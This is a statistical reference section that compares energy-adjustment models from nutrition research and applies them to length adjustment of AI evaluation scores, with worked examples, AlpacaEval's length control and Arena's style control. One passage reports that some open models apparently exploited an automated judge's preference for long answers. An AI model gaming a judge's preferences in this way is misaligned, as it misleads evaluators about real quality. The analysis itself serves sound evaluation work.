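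The ratio model's target of 0.40 is the substitution effect of 2.0 rescaled to 1% of a 2,000 kcal diet. Used alone, the model does worst when there is no common cause, which should be the easiest scenario. People who get a high share of their energy from sugar tend to eat less of other foods, which also raise glucose on average, so the estimate falls to 0.14. With a common cause, both versions come closer to 0.40, and the version with total energy reaches 0.39. Tomova and colleagues attribute this improvement to luck, because the confounding happened to push the estimates towards the true value.

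Most of these errors are small compared with the uncertainty in a single study. When there was no common cause, the middle 95% of the covariate model's estimates ran from 0.83 to 3.04, so an error of 0.06 would be undetectable in one study of 1,000 people. Of the estimates in the table, only the unadjusted 8.22 has a range (7.09 to 9.35) that clearly excludes the true value. Bias still matters because a larger study doesn't reduce it, and a meta-analysis can average away the random error but leave the bias.

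The all-components model's perfect record also depended on favorable conditions. The simulation generated glucose by adding up separate straight-line effects of seven nutrients, and the all-components model is a regression with exactly that form. It also included the right components, all measured without error. Its success shows that the method works under those conditions, but not how often real diets meet them.

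### Composite variable bias

The covariate model's 1.94 needs a different explanation from its 2.28 because it arose without confounding. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the median of 100,000 studies is accurate to within about 0.01. Tomova and colleagues call the problem *composite variable bias*. A composite variable, such as total energy, combines several others. They argue that when the parts have different effects, combining them loses information, and the composite's effect rarely equals the weighted average of the parts' effects.

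The term "weighted average" leaves open which weights to use. In the all-components model, glucose depends on sugar $S$ and the other nutrients $X_2$ to $X_7$:

$$Y = f_0 + f_1 S + f_2 X_2 + \dots + f_7 X_7$$

Tomova and colleagues define the substitution effect with weights $w_i$, where $w_i$ is nutrient $i$'s share of the energy that people get from everything except sugar:

$$g_1 = f_1 - \sum_{i=2}^{7} w_i f_i$$

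The covariate model uses other weights, which follow from the least-squares algebra. Start by predicting each of the other nutrients from sugar and total energy:

$$X_i = a_i - v_i S + h_i T + \text{error}$$

Here $v_i$ is how much less of nutrient $i$ people eat, on average, for each extra kilocalorie of sugar at the same total energy. The other nutrients add up to $T - S$, so the six values of $v_i$ must add up to 1. Putting these predictions into the all-components equation and collecting the terms in $S$ gives the covariate model's coefficient:

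$$c_1 = f_1 - \sum_{i=2}^{7} v_i f_i$$

The two formulas differ only in their weights. When the nutrients are unrelated to one another, $v_i$ is the variance of nutrient $i$ divided by the sum of the variances of all six. The regression therefore weights each nutrient by how much its intake varies from person to person, while the target weights it by how much of it people eat. If everybody ate 300 kcal of protein, protein would have a large share of intake but a regression weight of zero, because it would explain none of the differences in total energy.

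An example with two nutrients besides sugar shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose people get an average of 800 kcal each from starch and fat, with standard deviations of 200 kcal for starch and 100 kcal for fat. Suppose also that every 100 kcal raises glucose by 5 if it comes from sugar, 4 if it comes from starch, and 2 if it comes from fat.

| | Weight on starch | Weight on fat | Average effect of other food | Substitution effect of sugar |
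|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share of intake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| By variance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Both substitution effects are correct. If someone adds 100 kcal of sugar and cuts 50 kcal each of starch and fat, their glucose rises by 2.0. If they cut 80 kcal of starch and 20 kcal of fat instead, it rises by 1.4. The second swap matches the difference between people in the data who eat the same total calories but different amounts of sugar.

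The published estimate of 1.94 fits this account. It implies an average of 3.06 for the other nutrients, whereas weighting by intake gives 3.00. So without a common cause, the covariate model accurately estimates a slightly different substitution effect. The gap is a bias only if the researcher has already chosen intake shares as the weights. Neither set of weights is inherently right for dietary advice, because people who give up sugar may replace it with bread or fruit rather than a mix of everything else they eat.

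Different weighting is a weaker defence of the 2.28. When the nutrients have a common cause, the formula still holds and the weights still add up to 1, but some of them can be negative. The regression may then be comparing people who eat more sugar and more starch with people who eat much more fat. No one would recommend such a swap, so it makes more sense to treat the result as confounded. The partition model's 5.49 can't be defended this way, because an addition effect requires the other nutrients to stay the same, and they change in the comparison behind the 5.49.

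The all-components model avoids both problems because the researcher chooses the weights after fitting it. Its estimates are less precise because it has more coefficients to estimate, but with seven nutrients the loss of precision is small. The ranges from the simulation imply that a typical substitution estimate was off by about 0.57 with the covariate model and 0.58 with the all-components model when there was no common cause, and by about 0.61 and 0.57 when there was one. With dozens of foods and a small study, the all-components model could be less accurate than the covariate model.

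### The exchange of 2022

The paper concluded that none of the usual methods gave robust estimates of meaningful effects, which put decades of published research in doubt. Willett and Stampfer, who had helped start the practice in 1986, responded with their colleague Tobias in a letter to the same journal, *Re: Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* (2022). They objected on several grounds, and Tomova and colleagues replied to each objection.

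Both sides recommended planning an observational study as if it were a controlled feeding experiment, in which researchers decide what each group will eat. They disagreed about whether the all-components model fits that plan. According to the reply, the letter argued that the model isn't isocaloric, meaning it doesn't compare diets with equal energy. Tomova and colleagues responded that a model containing every source of energy necessarily controls for the total. Both are partly right. The sugar coefficient is an addition effect, so by itself it describes a diet with 100 kcal more energy. But subtracting one coefficient from another, or from a weighted average of the others, gives a comparison at equal energy.

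The two sides agreed that the covariate model has most trouble when the researcher hasn't specified which food sugar is replacing. Tomova and colleagues insisted that the trouble includes statistical bias, not only a vague question. The algebra of the weights partly supports each side, because the 1.94 comes from a question that leaves the weights open, while the 2.28 also contains confounding. The disagreement disappears if the question names a single replacement, such as protein, and the model includes every other nutrient, because the covariate model is then an exact rearrangement of the all-components model.

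The sharpest disagreement was over the ratio model, which the letter defended. Tomova and colleagues accepted that a dietary trial might sensibly set its goals in percentages of energy, but denied that a regression on a ratio would accurately estimate the effect of such a trial. They cited warnings about ratios from the statistician Karl Pearson in 1897 and later from Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. They argued that adding total energy as a separate term doesn't fully repair the model, because the ratio contains the reciprocal of total energy, $1/T$, and adjusting for $T$ is not the same as adjusting for $1/T$.

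But their simulation can't settle this point, because it assumed that 100 kcal of sugar has the same effect in everyone, which is the covariate model's assumption. If each percentage point of energy from sugar had the same effect in everyone instead, the ratio model with total energy would have the right form, not the covariate model. The 0.35 is therefore the ratio model's result when its assumption about the shape of the effect is false.

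The exchange did not produce a consensus. The 2023 retrospective *Total Energy Intake* still called energy adjustment critical and acknowledged continuing debate about when and how to do it.

### Foods instead of nutrients

Later in 2022, Tomova and colleagues tested their own preferred model under harder conditions. They simulated nine food groups, such as meat, fish and dairy, each made up of the same seven macronutrients plus water. Glucose still depended on the nutrients, but some of the regressions contained only the foods, so they divided the diet into the wrong components, as analyses of real diets often do. The simulations had no confounding or measurement error. The table compares the results with the values the researchers expected from the nutrients in each food. The fixed-total models adjust for total energy when the food is in kilocalories and for the total weight of food when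 it is in grams.

| Substitution | Expected effect | Fixed-total model | All-components model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar for the average of other nutrients, per 100 kcal | 1.75 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| Meat for fish, per 100 kcal | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Meat for the average of other foods, per 100 kcal | −0.78 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Meat for fish, per 100 g | 5.15 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Meat for the average of five other food groups, per 100 g | 1.44 | 4.60 | 5.42 |
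| Meat for the average of other foods, per 100 g | 6.48 | 8.14 | 6.06 |

The all-components model is exact for nutrients but not for foods. In the third row it recovers only about 60% of the expected effect, and in the fifth it is further from the expected value than the fixed-total model. Tomova and colleagues attribute this to every food being a composite. Two people can eat the same amount of meat and get different amounts of saturated fat from it, so a single coefficient for meat averages over different compositions. The same is true of nutrients to some extent, since "protein" and "saturated fat" are also groups of substances. The accuracy of an all-components model therefore depends on which components it includes.

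The estimates for swapping one single food for another were fairly close to the expected values, and the two models gave identical estimates. The largest errors came from models that combined foods in grams with total energy in kilocalories. For eating meat instead of fish, such a model gave −0.94 per 100 g, but the expected effect was +5.15 per 100 g and +0.16 per 100 kcal. Tomova and colleagues could find no consistent meaning for these coefficients.

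In *Food substitutions revisited*, an editorial on the second paper, Ibsen and Dahm (2022) compared the models by reanalysing data on 53,135 Danes, 6,877 of whom developed type 2 diabetes. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups develop a disease, for eating fish instead of processed red meat. A model with mixed units gave 0.97, slightly favouring fish. A fixed-total model entirely in kilocalories gave 1.02, and an all-components model in kilocalories gave 0.96. Poultry showed a similar pattern, but all the models gave 0.97 for unprocessed red meat. The 95% confidence intervals for fish overlapped heavily, so the change of direction is weak evidence that the models conflict. The algebra can't explain the change either, because the fixed-total and all-components models agree exactly when they contain the same parts. The formulas in the editorial, however,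 listed different sets of other foods.

*Food Substitution Modeling Approaches* (Roosdorp, Fridén and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 1,063 Swedish men aged about 70, of whom 723 died during 20 years of follow-up. For replacing ordinary milk with fermented milk such as yogurt, the hazard ratios for death lay between 0.80 and 0.87 across six models, whatever the units and however many other foods the model included. The results varied more when the model didn't name the food that milk replaced. The hazard ratio for the quarter of men who drank the most ordinary milk, compared with the quarter who drank the least, was 1.18 (interval 0.95 to 1.48) with mixed units and 1.00 (0.80 to 1.25) with everything in kilocalories, though these intervals overlapped.

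Roosdorp and colleagues concluded that the choice of model may not always change the estimate much, although it does change what the estimate means. Their results are reassuring about swaps between two named foods, which were also the safest case in the simulations. These results can't show that any of the models is unbiased, because no one knows the true effect of yogurt on these men's survival, and unmeasured differences between yogurt eaters and milk drinkers would affect all six models alike.

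### Whether energy adjustment cancels reporting errors

Defenders of energy adjustment also argue that it reduces error from misreported diets, a reason separate from confounding. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program lists this as one of two main reasons to adjust. Adjustment reduces this error best if each person misreports all foods by the same factor.

Someone who eats 2,000 kcal a day, including 450 from sugar, and reports 80% of everything will report 1,600 kcal in total and 360 from sugar. Reported sugar is then 90 kcal too low, but sugar's share of energy is still correct, at 22.5%. The residual model removes most of the error. If people generally get 20% of their energy from sugar, this person's true residual is 50 kcal and their reported residual is 40, an error of only 10 kcal.

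This benefit applies to the composition of the diet. Dividing by reported energy can't restore the true amounts, because a researcher can't tell from the questionnaire that the person really eats 2,000 kcal. Estimating the addition effect requires those amounts, so the cancellation helps much less with it.

Researchers cannot easily test whether people's errors are shared in this way. They can compare a questionnaire with participants' own food records, but if the same people under-report in both, the two can agree and still be wrong.

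A comparison with something other than self-reported food is more informative. *Dietary fat underreporting and risk estimation* compared protein's share of reported energy with a reference share that used estimated energy expenditure. It treated protein's share as over-reported and fat's as under-reported, and moved the excess from protein to fat. For example, if someone's questionnaire shows 18% of energy from protein and 30% from fat, and the reference value for protein is 15%, the corrected figure for fat is 33%. Dividing by energy can't remove this error, because the error is in the shares themselves. The correction, however, assumes that all the excess protein belongs to fat, and even a small error in estimated energy expenditure can produce a substantial error in the reference share for protein.

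In their reply to Willett and his co-authors, Tomova and colleagues argued that misreporting strengthens the case for the all-components model. They wrote that, unless the study is small, including every component gives the regression the most information about how the errors are related. They added simulations with several kinds of measurement error to their online code and reported that the all-components model was again the most accurate for every effect they had originally estimated.

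That result can't hold for every pattern of error. If each person misreports all foods by a single factor of their own, and sugar's share of energy is what affects glucose, then the ratio model's measure of that share is free of error, while every variable in the all-components model contains error. If people under-report fat more than protein, the ratio model loses this advantage. Choosing between the models on these grounds therefore requires a validation study of how people misreport each food, which Kipnis and colleagues also recommended in 1997.

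## Translating the four models from diets to AI responses

To apply the four energy-adjustment models to AI scores, an evaluator must first decide what replaces sugar as the exposure, the supposed cause under study. In a comparison of two AI models, the exposure is which model wrote the response, the total is the response's length, and the outcome is its score. Length and score have clear counterparts in a diet study, but the exposure does not, because a model's identity is not part of the text it writes.

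| Role | Diet study | Comparison of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person | A response |
| Exposure | Energy from sugar | Which model wrote the response |
| Total | Energy from all food | Length |
| Relation of exposure to total | Part of it | Cause of it |
| Outcome | Blood glucose | Score |
| Variable usually adjusted | Sugar intake | Score |

The last row matters as much as the fourth. Nutrition researchers who use residuals or ratios transform the exposure and leave the outcome, such as blood glucose, unchanged, whereas AI evaluators usually transform the score.

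### What becomes of each model

The covariate model is easy to write down for AI scores. Let $M$ be 1 if model B wrote the response and 0 if model A did, let $L$ be length, and let $Y$ be the score:

$$Y = c_0 + c_1 M + c_2 L$$

In a diet study, $c_1$ is a substitution effect. For AI responses, it is the gap between A and B at equal length, because replacing A with B at a fixed length displaces nothing. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) use this kind of model in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They treat length as a mediator and estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as its opponent's.

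A literal translation of the residual model would use length to predict which model wrote each response, then relate the score to the residual. By the same least-squares algebra as for diets, this would give the covariate model's $c_1$. Evaluators instead predict the score from length and keep that residual. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. In one test, they pooled the responses of 184 language models, estimated the typical reward at each length, and subtracted it. This method removes length from the score but not from the exposure, which is the model that wrote the response, so the result need not equal $c_1$.

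The ratio model has to change for AI responses. In diet studies, it divides sugar by total energy to get sugar's share of the diet, but dividing "written by B" by length has no useful meaning. Evaluators therefore divide the score by length, which changes the outcome from points to points per thousand characters.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts medical benchmark scores for length by both subtraction and division. A response's score is the share of available rubric points it earns. The subtraction method takes off 0.058 for every 1,000 characters above a reference length and adds the same amount for every 1,000 below it. A separate chart shows the score multiplied by 2,000 and divided by the number of characters. On one set of tasks, the subtraction method raised Kimi-K3's score from 0.442 to 0.456,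 moving it into second place, and lowered Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's from 0.453 to 0.407. According to *MDIA* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, subtracts about 0.029 per 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, which is roughly half of Zhao's rate.

Only the partition model carries over literally, because needed and excess text add up to a response's length just as energy from sugar and from other food adds up to total energy. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 simple prompts and counted any characters beyond that length as excess. If the minimal answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris.", the response has 31 characters, of which 5 are needed and 26 are excess.

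There is also evidence that the two parts affect scores differently. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to score written test answers. Duplicating an answer lowered its score by 0.24 standard deviations, and adding a restatement of the question's scenario changed it by 0.01 at most. Text with new content can matter much more. In Soumik's test, all five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one with its end cut off.

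### A worked example

Suppose models A and B give equally many responses. The example is a construction for this reference, and its numbers describe no real models. Let $N$ be needed text and $S$ surplus text, both in thousands of characters. Every response's score follows this formula exactly:

$$Y = 43 + 5N - S + 4M$$

An extra 1,000 characters of needed text adds 5 points, and the same amount of surplus text subtracts 1. B also gets 4 points for qualities unrelated to the amount of text, such as accuracy.

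| Model | Mean needed text | Mean surplus text | Mean length | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 43 + 7.5 − 0.5 = 50 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 43 + 10 − 1 + 4 = 56 |

Within each model, needed and surplus text vary independently, each with a variance of 0.375 (a standard deviation of about 610 characters). Surplus text can't be negative, so its distribution must be skewed, with little surplus in many responses and a lot in a few.

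**The raw gap** is 56 − 50 = 6 points. It consists of B's 4 points for other qualities, plus 2.5 for its extra needed text, minus 0.5 for its extra surplus text.

**With length as a covariate**, the gap depends on the length slope among responses by the same model. Length has a variance of 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, and its covariance with the score is 5 × 0.375 − 1 × 0.375 = 1.5, so the slope is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 points per thousand characters. A response that is 1,000 characters longer than another by the same model has, on average, 500 more needed characters, which add 2.5 points, and 500 more surplus characters, which subtract 0.5. B's responses average 1,000 characters more than A's, so the equal-length gap is 6 − 2 = 4. This matches the 4 in the formula because B's extra text is also half needed and half surplus, and the two numbers would differ with a different mixture.

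**The residual method** gives a smaller gap when the evaluator fits one line to all the responses, regardless of which model wrote them. The slope of this pooled line also reflects the difference between the models. Their mean lengths are 0.5 thousand characters above and below the overall mean of 2.5, which raises the variance of length from 0.75 to 1.0. Their mean scores are 3 points above and below the overall mean of 53, which raises the covariance from 1.5 to 3.0. The pooled slope is therefore 3 points per thousand characters.

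This line predicts 51.5 points for a response of A's average length and 54.5 for a response of B's average length. A scores 1.5 points below its prediction and B scores 1.5 above, so B leads by 3. The slope of the pooled line includes some of B's advantage in other qualities as well as the effect of length, because B's responses are also longer.

The nutrition researchers' version avoids this error. Each extra 1,000 characters raises the predicted value of $M$ by 0.25. Subtracting the prediction from $M$ leaves a residual whose variance is 0.1875 and whose covariance with the score is 0.75. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 4, the same result as the covariate model.

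**The ratio method** divides mean score by mean length. A gets 50 / 2 = 25.0 points per thousand characters and B gets 56 / 3 = 18.7, so A ranks higher.

**Holding only surplus text equal** increases B's lead from the raw 6 points to 6.5. Surplus text lowers the score by 1 point per thousand characters, and B averages 500 more characters of it, so removing the difference adds 0.5 points. The adjusted lead still includes the 2.5 points B gains from its extra needed text.

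| Method | B's lead | Question that the number answers |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6 | How much higher do B's responses score as written? |
| Length as a covariate | 4 | How much higher would B score if both models' responses had the same length? |
| Residual from the pooled slope | 3 | How much further above the score predicted from length is B than A, if one line predicts both? |
| Score per thousand characters | −6.3 (18.7 against 25.0) | Which model earns more points for the amount of text it writes? |
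| Surplus text alone held equal | 6.5 | How much higher would B score if both models wrote the same amount of surplus text? |

Four of these questions could matter to someone choosing a model. Few people would ask the third for its own sake, and an evaluator who reports 3 as the equal-length gap underestimates that gap by one point.

In real data, the length slope also depends on which responses the evaluator compares. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an analysis of medical answers, found that doubling a response's length was associated with a 0.59-point rise in rubric score on one set of questions. That estimate compares scores the same judge gave to answers to the same question, and it adjusts for which model wrote each answer. Its method is therefore closer to the one behind the example's slope of 2 than to the one behind the pooled slope of 3.

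Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that the relationship between length and score can almost disappear when comparing models. Among answers to the same exam question, longer ones tended to score higher, and the median rank correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Yet three sets of answers averaging about 520 characters earned 86.8% of full marks, and three averaging about 230 characters earned 87.5%. Lin argues that an answer covering more of the rubric is both longer and better, while a wordier style earns no extra marks. The study had only 24 questions and six sets of answers, so it can't rule out a modest effect of length.

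The example also assumes that scores change linearly with the amount of text. In *MDIA*'s data, the mean rubric score was 0.47 for responses under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. These averages do not isolate the effect of length, because different questions may call for different lengths. But they suggest that a single slope could be too low for short responses and too high for long ones.

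### Which reasons for adjusting carry over

Willett and colleagues gave three reasons for energy adjustment, and confounding is the least relevant of them to a comparison of models. If an evaluator gives every model the same prompts, no hidden cause of high scores can influence which model writes each response, so the raw difference in their scores needs no adjustment for confounding.

Confounding by the prompt remains a problem for the length slope. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical questions. But, as they point out, asking for a concise or detailed answer changes its content as well as its length.

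The second reason, that people can't easily change their total energy intake, doesn't carry over exactly, because nothing comparable limits how much a model writes. In Zhao's experiment, the median response from DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from about 506 characters to 1,905 when the prompt asked for detail instead of brevity. The reader's time is the closest counterpart to a fixed energy requirement.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many proposed code changes, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. These results concern the volume of work, not the length of individual answers, but they show that people can run out of time to read when AI speeds up writing.

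Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) provide a rough conversion from length to time in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*. They trained a model on eye-tracking data and used it to predict reading times for news articles rewritten by AI. The predictions came to about 233 milliseconds per word. At six characters per word, including the space, an average response from A would take about 78 seconds to read and one from B about 117. In ten minutes, someone could read seven or eight responses from A or five from B.

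If every response is useful to the reader, A provides more points in that time, which matches the ratio method's ranking. B is better for someone who needs one good answer and has two minutes to read it. The conversion is only approximate because the AI rewrites were shorter than the human originals but took longer to read per word.

A limit on reading time therefore differs from a fixed energy intake, because a longer response takes time from other responses without necessarily changing its own composition. Substitution within a response happens only if each response has its own limit. Under a cap of 2,000 characters, replacing 100 characters of surplus text with needed text would raise the score in the example by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 points, which nutrition researchers would call a substitution effect.

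The third reason, removing irrelevant variation, applies better to prompts than to length. Dubois and colleagues include each instruction's difficulty in their regression because it explains some of the variation in results and makes the estimates more precise. The choice of model doesn't affect an instruction's difficulty, so adjusting for it leaves the meaning of the comparison largely unchanged. Adjusting for length can also reduce unexplained variation, but it replaces the raw gap between models with the gap at equal length.

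The argument from measurement error does not apply to AI responses, because software can count the characters in a response exactly. Diet questionnaires are less accurate. Hörnell, Berg and colleagues (2017), in *An Extension of the STROBE Statement for Observational Studies in Nutritional Epidemiology*, note that listing more foods on a questionnaire tends to raise the intake that people report. Evaluators still have to choose a unit of length. Token counts depend on the software that splits up the text, which is why Borisov and colleagues count characters.

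An evaluator who separates needed from surplus text reintroduces error, because people can disagree about what a question requires. The total length is known exactly, so every character wrongly counted as needed is missing from the surplus. Dividing by length can't cancel these equal and opposite errors, whereas errors in reported diets partly cancel in a ratio.

Wacholder and colleagues showed that no regression can separate the effect of energy itself from the specific effects of its sources. Text has the same problem if every character is either needed or surplus. The example's scores fit a judge that ignores length itself, adds 5 points per thousand characters of needed text and subtracts 1 per thousand characters of surplus text. The scores would be the same if the judge added 5 points per thousand characters of any text and subtracted 6 for surplus text, or if it subtracted 1 for any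 text and added 6 for needed text. For any response, all three rules give the same score, so more data would not help determine how much the judge rewards length itself.

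## Comparing models with length as a covariate

In the worked example, a regression on both model identity and length recovered the equal-length gap of 4 points, while the residual method, which uses a pooled slope, gave 3. The regression did better because it estimates the length slope from differences among responses by the same model.

The covariate model also works well with paired comparisons, where both models answer the same prompt. A request for an essay lengthens both responses, so the prompt's effect on length mostly cancels out of the difference between them. The data determine the size and sign of the correction. If length doesn't affect a judge's scores, the slope is near zero and the correction barely changes them. If a reward model gives verbose answers lower scores, as some newer ones do, the slope is negative and the correction raises the wordier model's score, whereas a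 fixed penalty per character would lower it further. The result stays in the original units, and evaluators can calculate it from comparisons they already have.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known example dates from 2024. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and for each one the judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with three terms that add up to the log-odds of a win for model $m$ over baseline $b$:

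$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns log-odds into a probability.

The model term is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

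The length term divides the difference between the two responses' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences. It then applies the tanh function, which is nearly linear near zero but levels off below 1, so going from one standard deviation longer to two adds much less than going from zero to one. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the judge's length preference in this matchup.

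The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Each instruction $x$ has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how strongly that difficulty affects the result for this pair of models.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulties from all the models together. They then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. They also mildly penalized large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, mainly to stop developers from gaming the correction by truncating weak responses.

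The adjusted win rate is the average predicted probability of winning across all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36 and the chance of winning is 59%. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

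The adjusted figure still behaves like a win rate. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, because the strengths and instruction coefficients cancel and the length difference is zero. Dubois and colleagues call this identity. They also wanted symmetry, meaning that if $m$ beats $b$ 60% of the time, $b$ must beat $m$ 40% of the time. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The total therefore changes sign, and since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, 60% becomes 40%. Any extra term that changes sign when the models are swapped, such as a difference in the number of bullet points, would preserve both properties.

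The correction changed the March 2024 leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned by Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Proprietary models generally gained, while the models that lost the most were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

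### What the AlpacaEval tests can establish

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They asked six models either to be as concise as possible while including everything necessary, or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise and detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise and detailed | Share of the change that remains |
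|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (gpt4_1106_preview) | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% | 2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 33.8% | 58% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 30.3% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 22.0% | 67% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0%, 2.9% | 4.5%, 6.8% | 115% |

The last column shows the adjusted change in log-odds divided by the raw change. This is a rough calculation from the published win rates, which were converted to log-odds because the regression adds its terms on that scale. GPT-4 Turbo, which Dubois and colleagues emphasise, is one of the two models for which the correction worked best. For most of the others, more than half of the change remained after adjustment.

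Adjusting for length reduced the normalised standard deviation of the win rates across the prompts from 25% to 10%. If normalising means dividing by the average win rate, some of that reduction came from higher averages. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the average win rate rose from about 16% to 29%, while the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points.

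It isn't clear how much a model's length-adjusted score should still change when the model is asked for more detail. The request adds content as well as words, so some of the improvement may be deserved. A small change also isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that gave every response the same score would show no change at all.

In a second test, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical gap between a model's positions in the two rankings fell from nearly four places to just over two. A bootstrap test, which recalculates the correlations on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

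The votes were not adjusted for length, and Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the ranking based on those votes is an odd target for a method meant to remove a length preference. Dubois and colleagues treated the votes as a "silver standard" and acknowledged that voters might respond to surface features.

The correlation could rise simply because the judge favors length more than voters do. Suppose 1,000 extra characters add 3 points to the judge's score and 1 point to the voters'. The uncorrected scores then overvalue length by 2 points relative to the votes, and the corrected scores undervalue it by 1. The correction improves agreement, but removing only two-thirds of the judge's preference would match the votes exactly. The higher correlation is therefore good evidence that the adjusted benchmark predicts ordinary votes better, but much weaker evidence that it estimates the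 equal-length gap correctly. A better test of that estimate would be to compare it with votes adjusted for length in the same way, which Arena didn't publish until later in 2024.

### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post from the research group that started Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the number of tokens in each response and its counts of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. If response A has an amount $f_A$ of some feature and response B has $f_B$, the regression starts from the difference divided by the sum, which LMSYS then normalises:

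$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Arena divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more on top of 20 than on top of 500. AlpacaEval's tanh depends only on the absolute difference and levels off when that difference is large. The table compares the two, assuming a standard deviation of 500 tokens for AlpacaEval and omitting Arena's final normalising step.

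| Lengths in tokens | Difference | AlpacaEval's feature | Arena's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 2,500 and 500 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

All of these features equal zero when the responses have the same length, so both regressions are meant to compare models at equal length. But if a feature's shape doesn't match how length affects the scorer's judgments, the estimates of the models' strengths will include some of the effect of length.

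Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the coefficients for the three markdown features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If each feature was normalised to units of its standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The coefficients also depend on which features are included. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer responses contain more lists. Leaving out markdown raised the coefficient for length only to 0.267.

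LMSYS also published rankings with each control on its own:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone dropped Grok-2-mini by nine places but moved Claude 3 Opus by only two. Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus by eight. The markdown-only ranking also partly adjusts for length, because lists and headers serve as proxies for length when the regression omits it.

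Arena still uses style control in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding style features as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes them as an extension. Arena also keeps a text ranking without style control. In one 2026 version of it, a Google model led an Anthropic model by 1526 (±7) to 1516 (±7). Adjusting for style could easily reverse a lead this small. The rating scale doesn't affect the order. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings.

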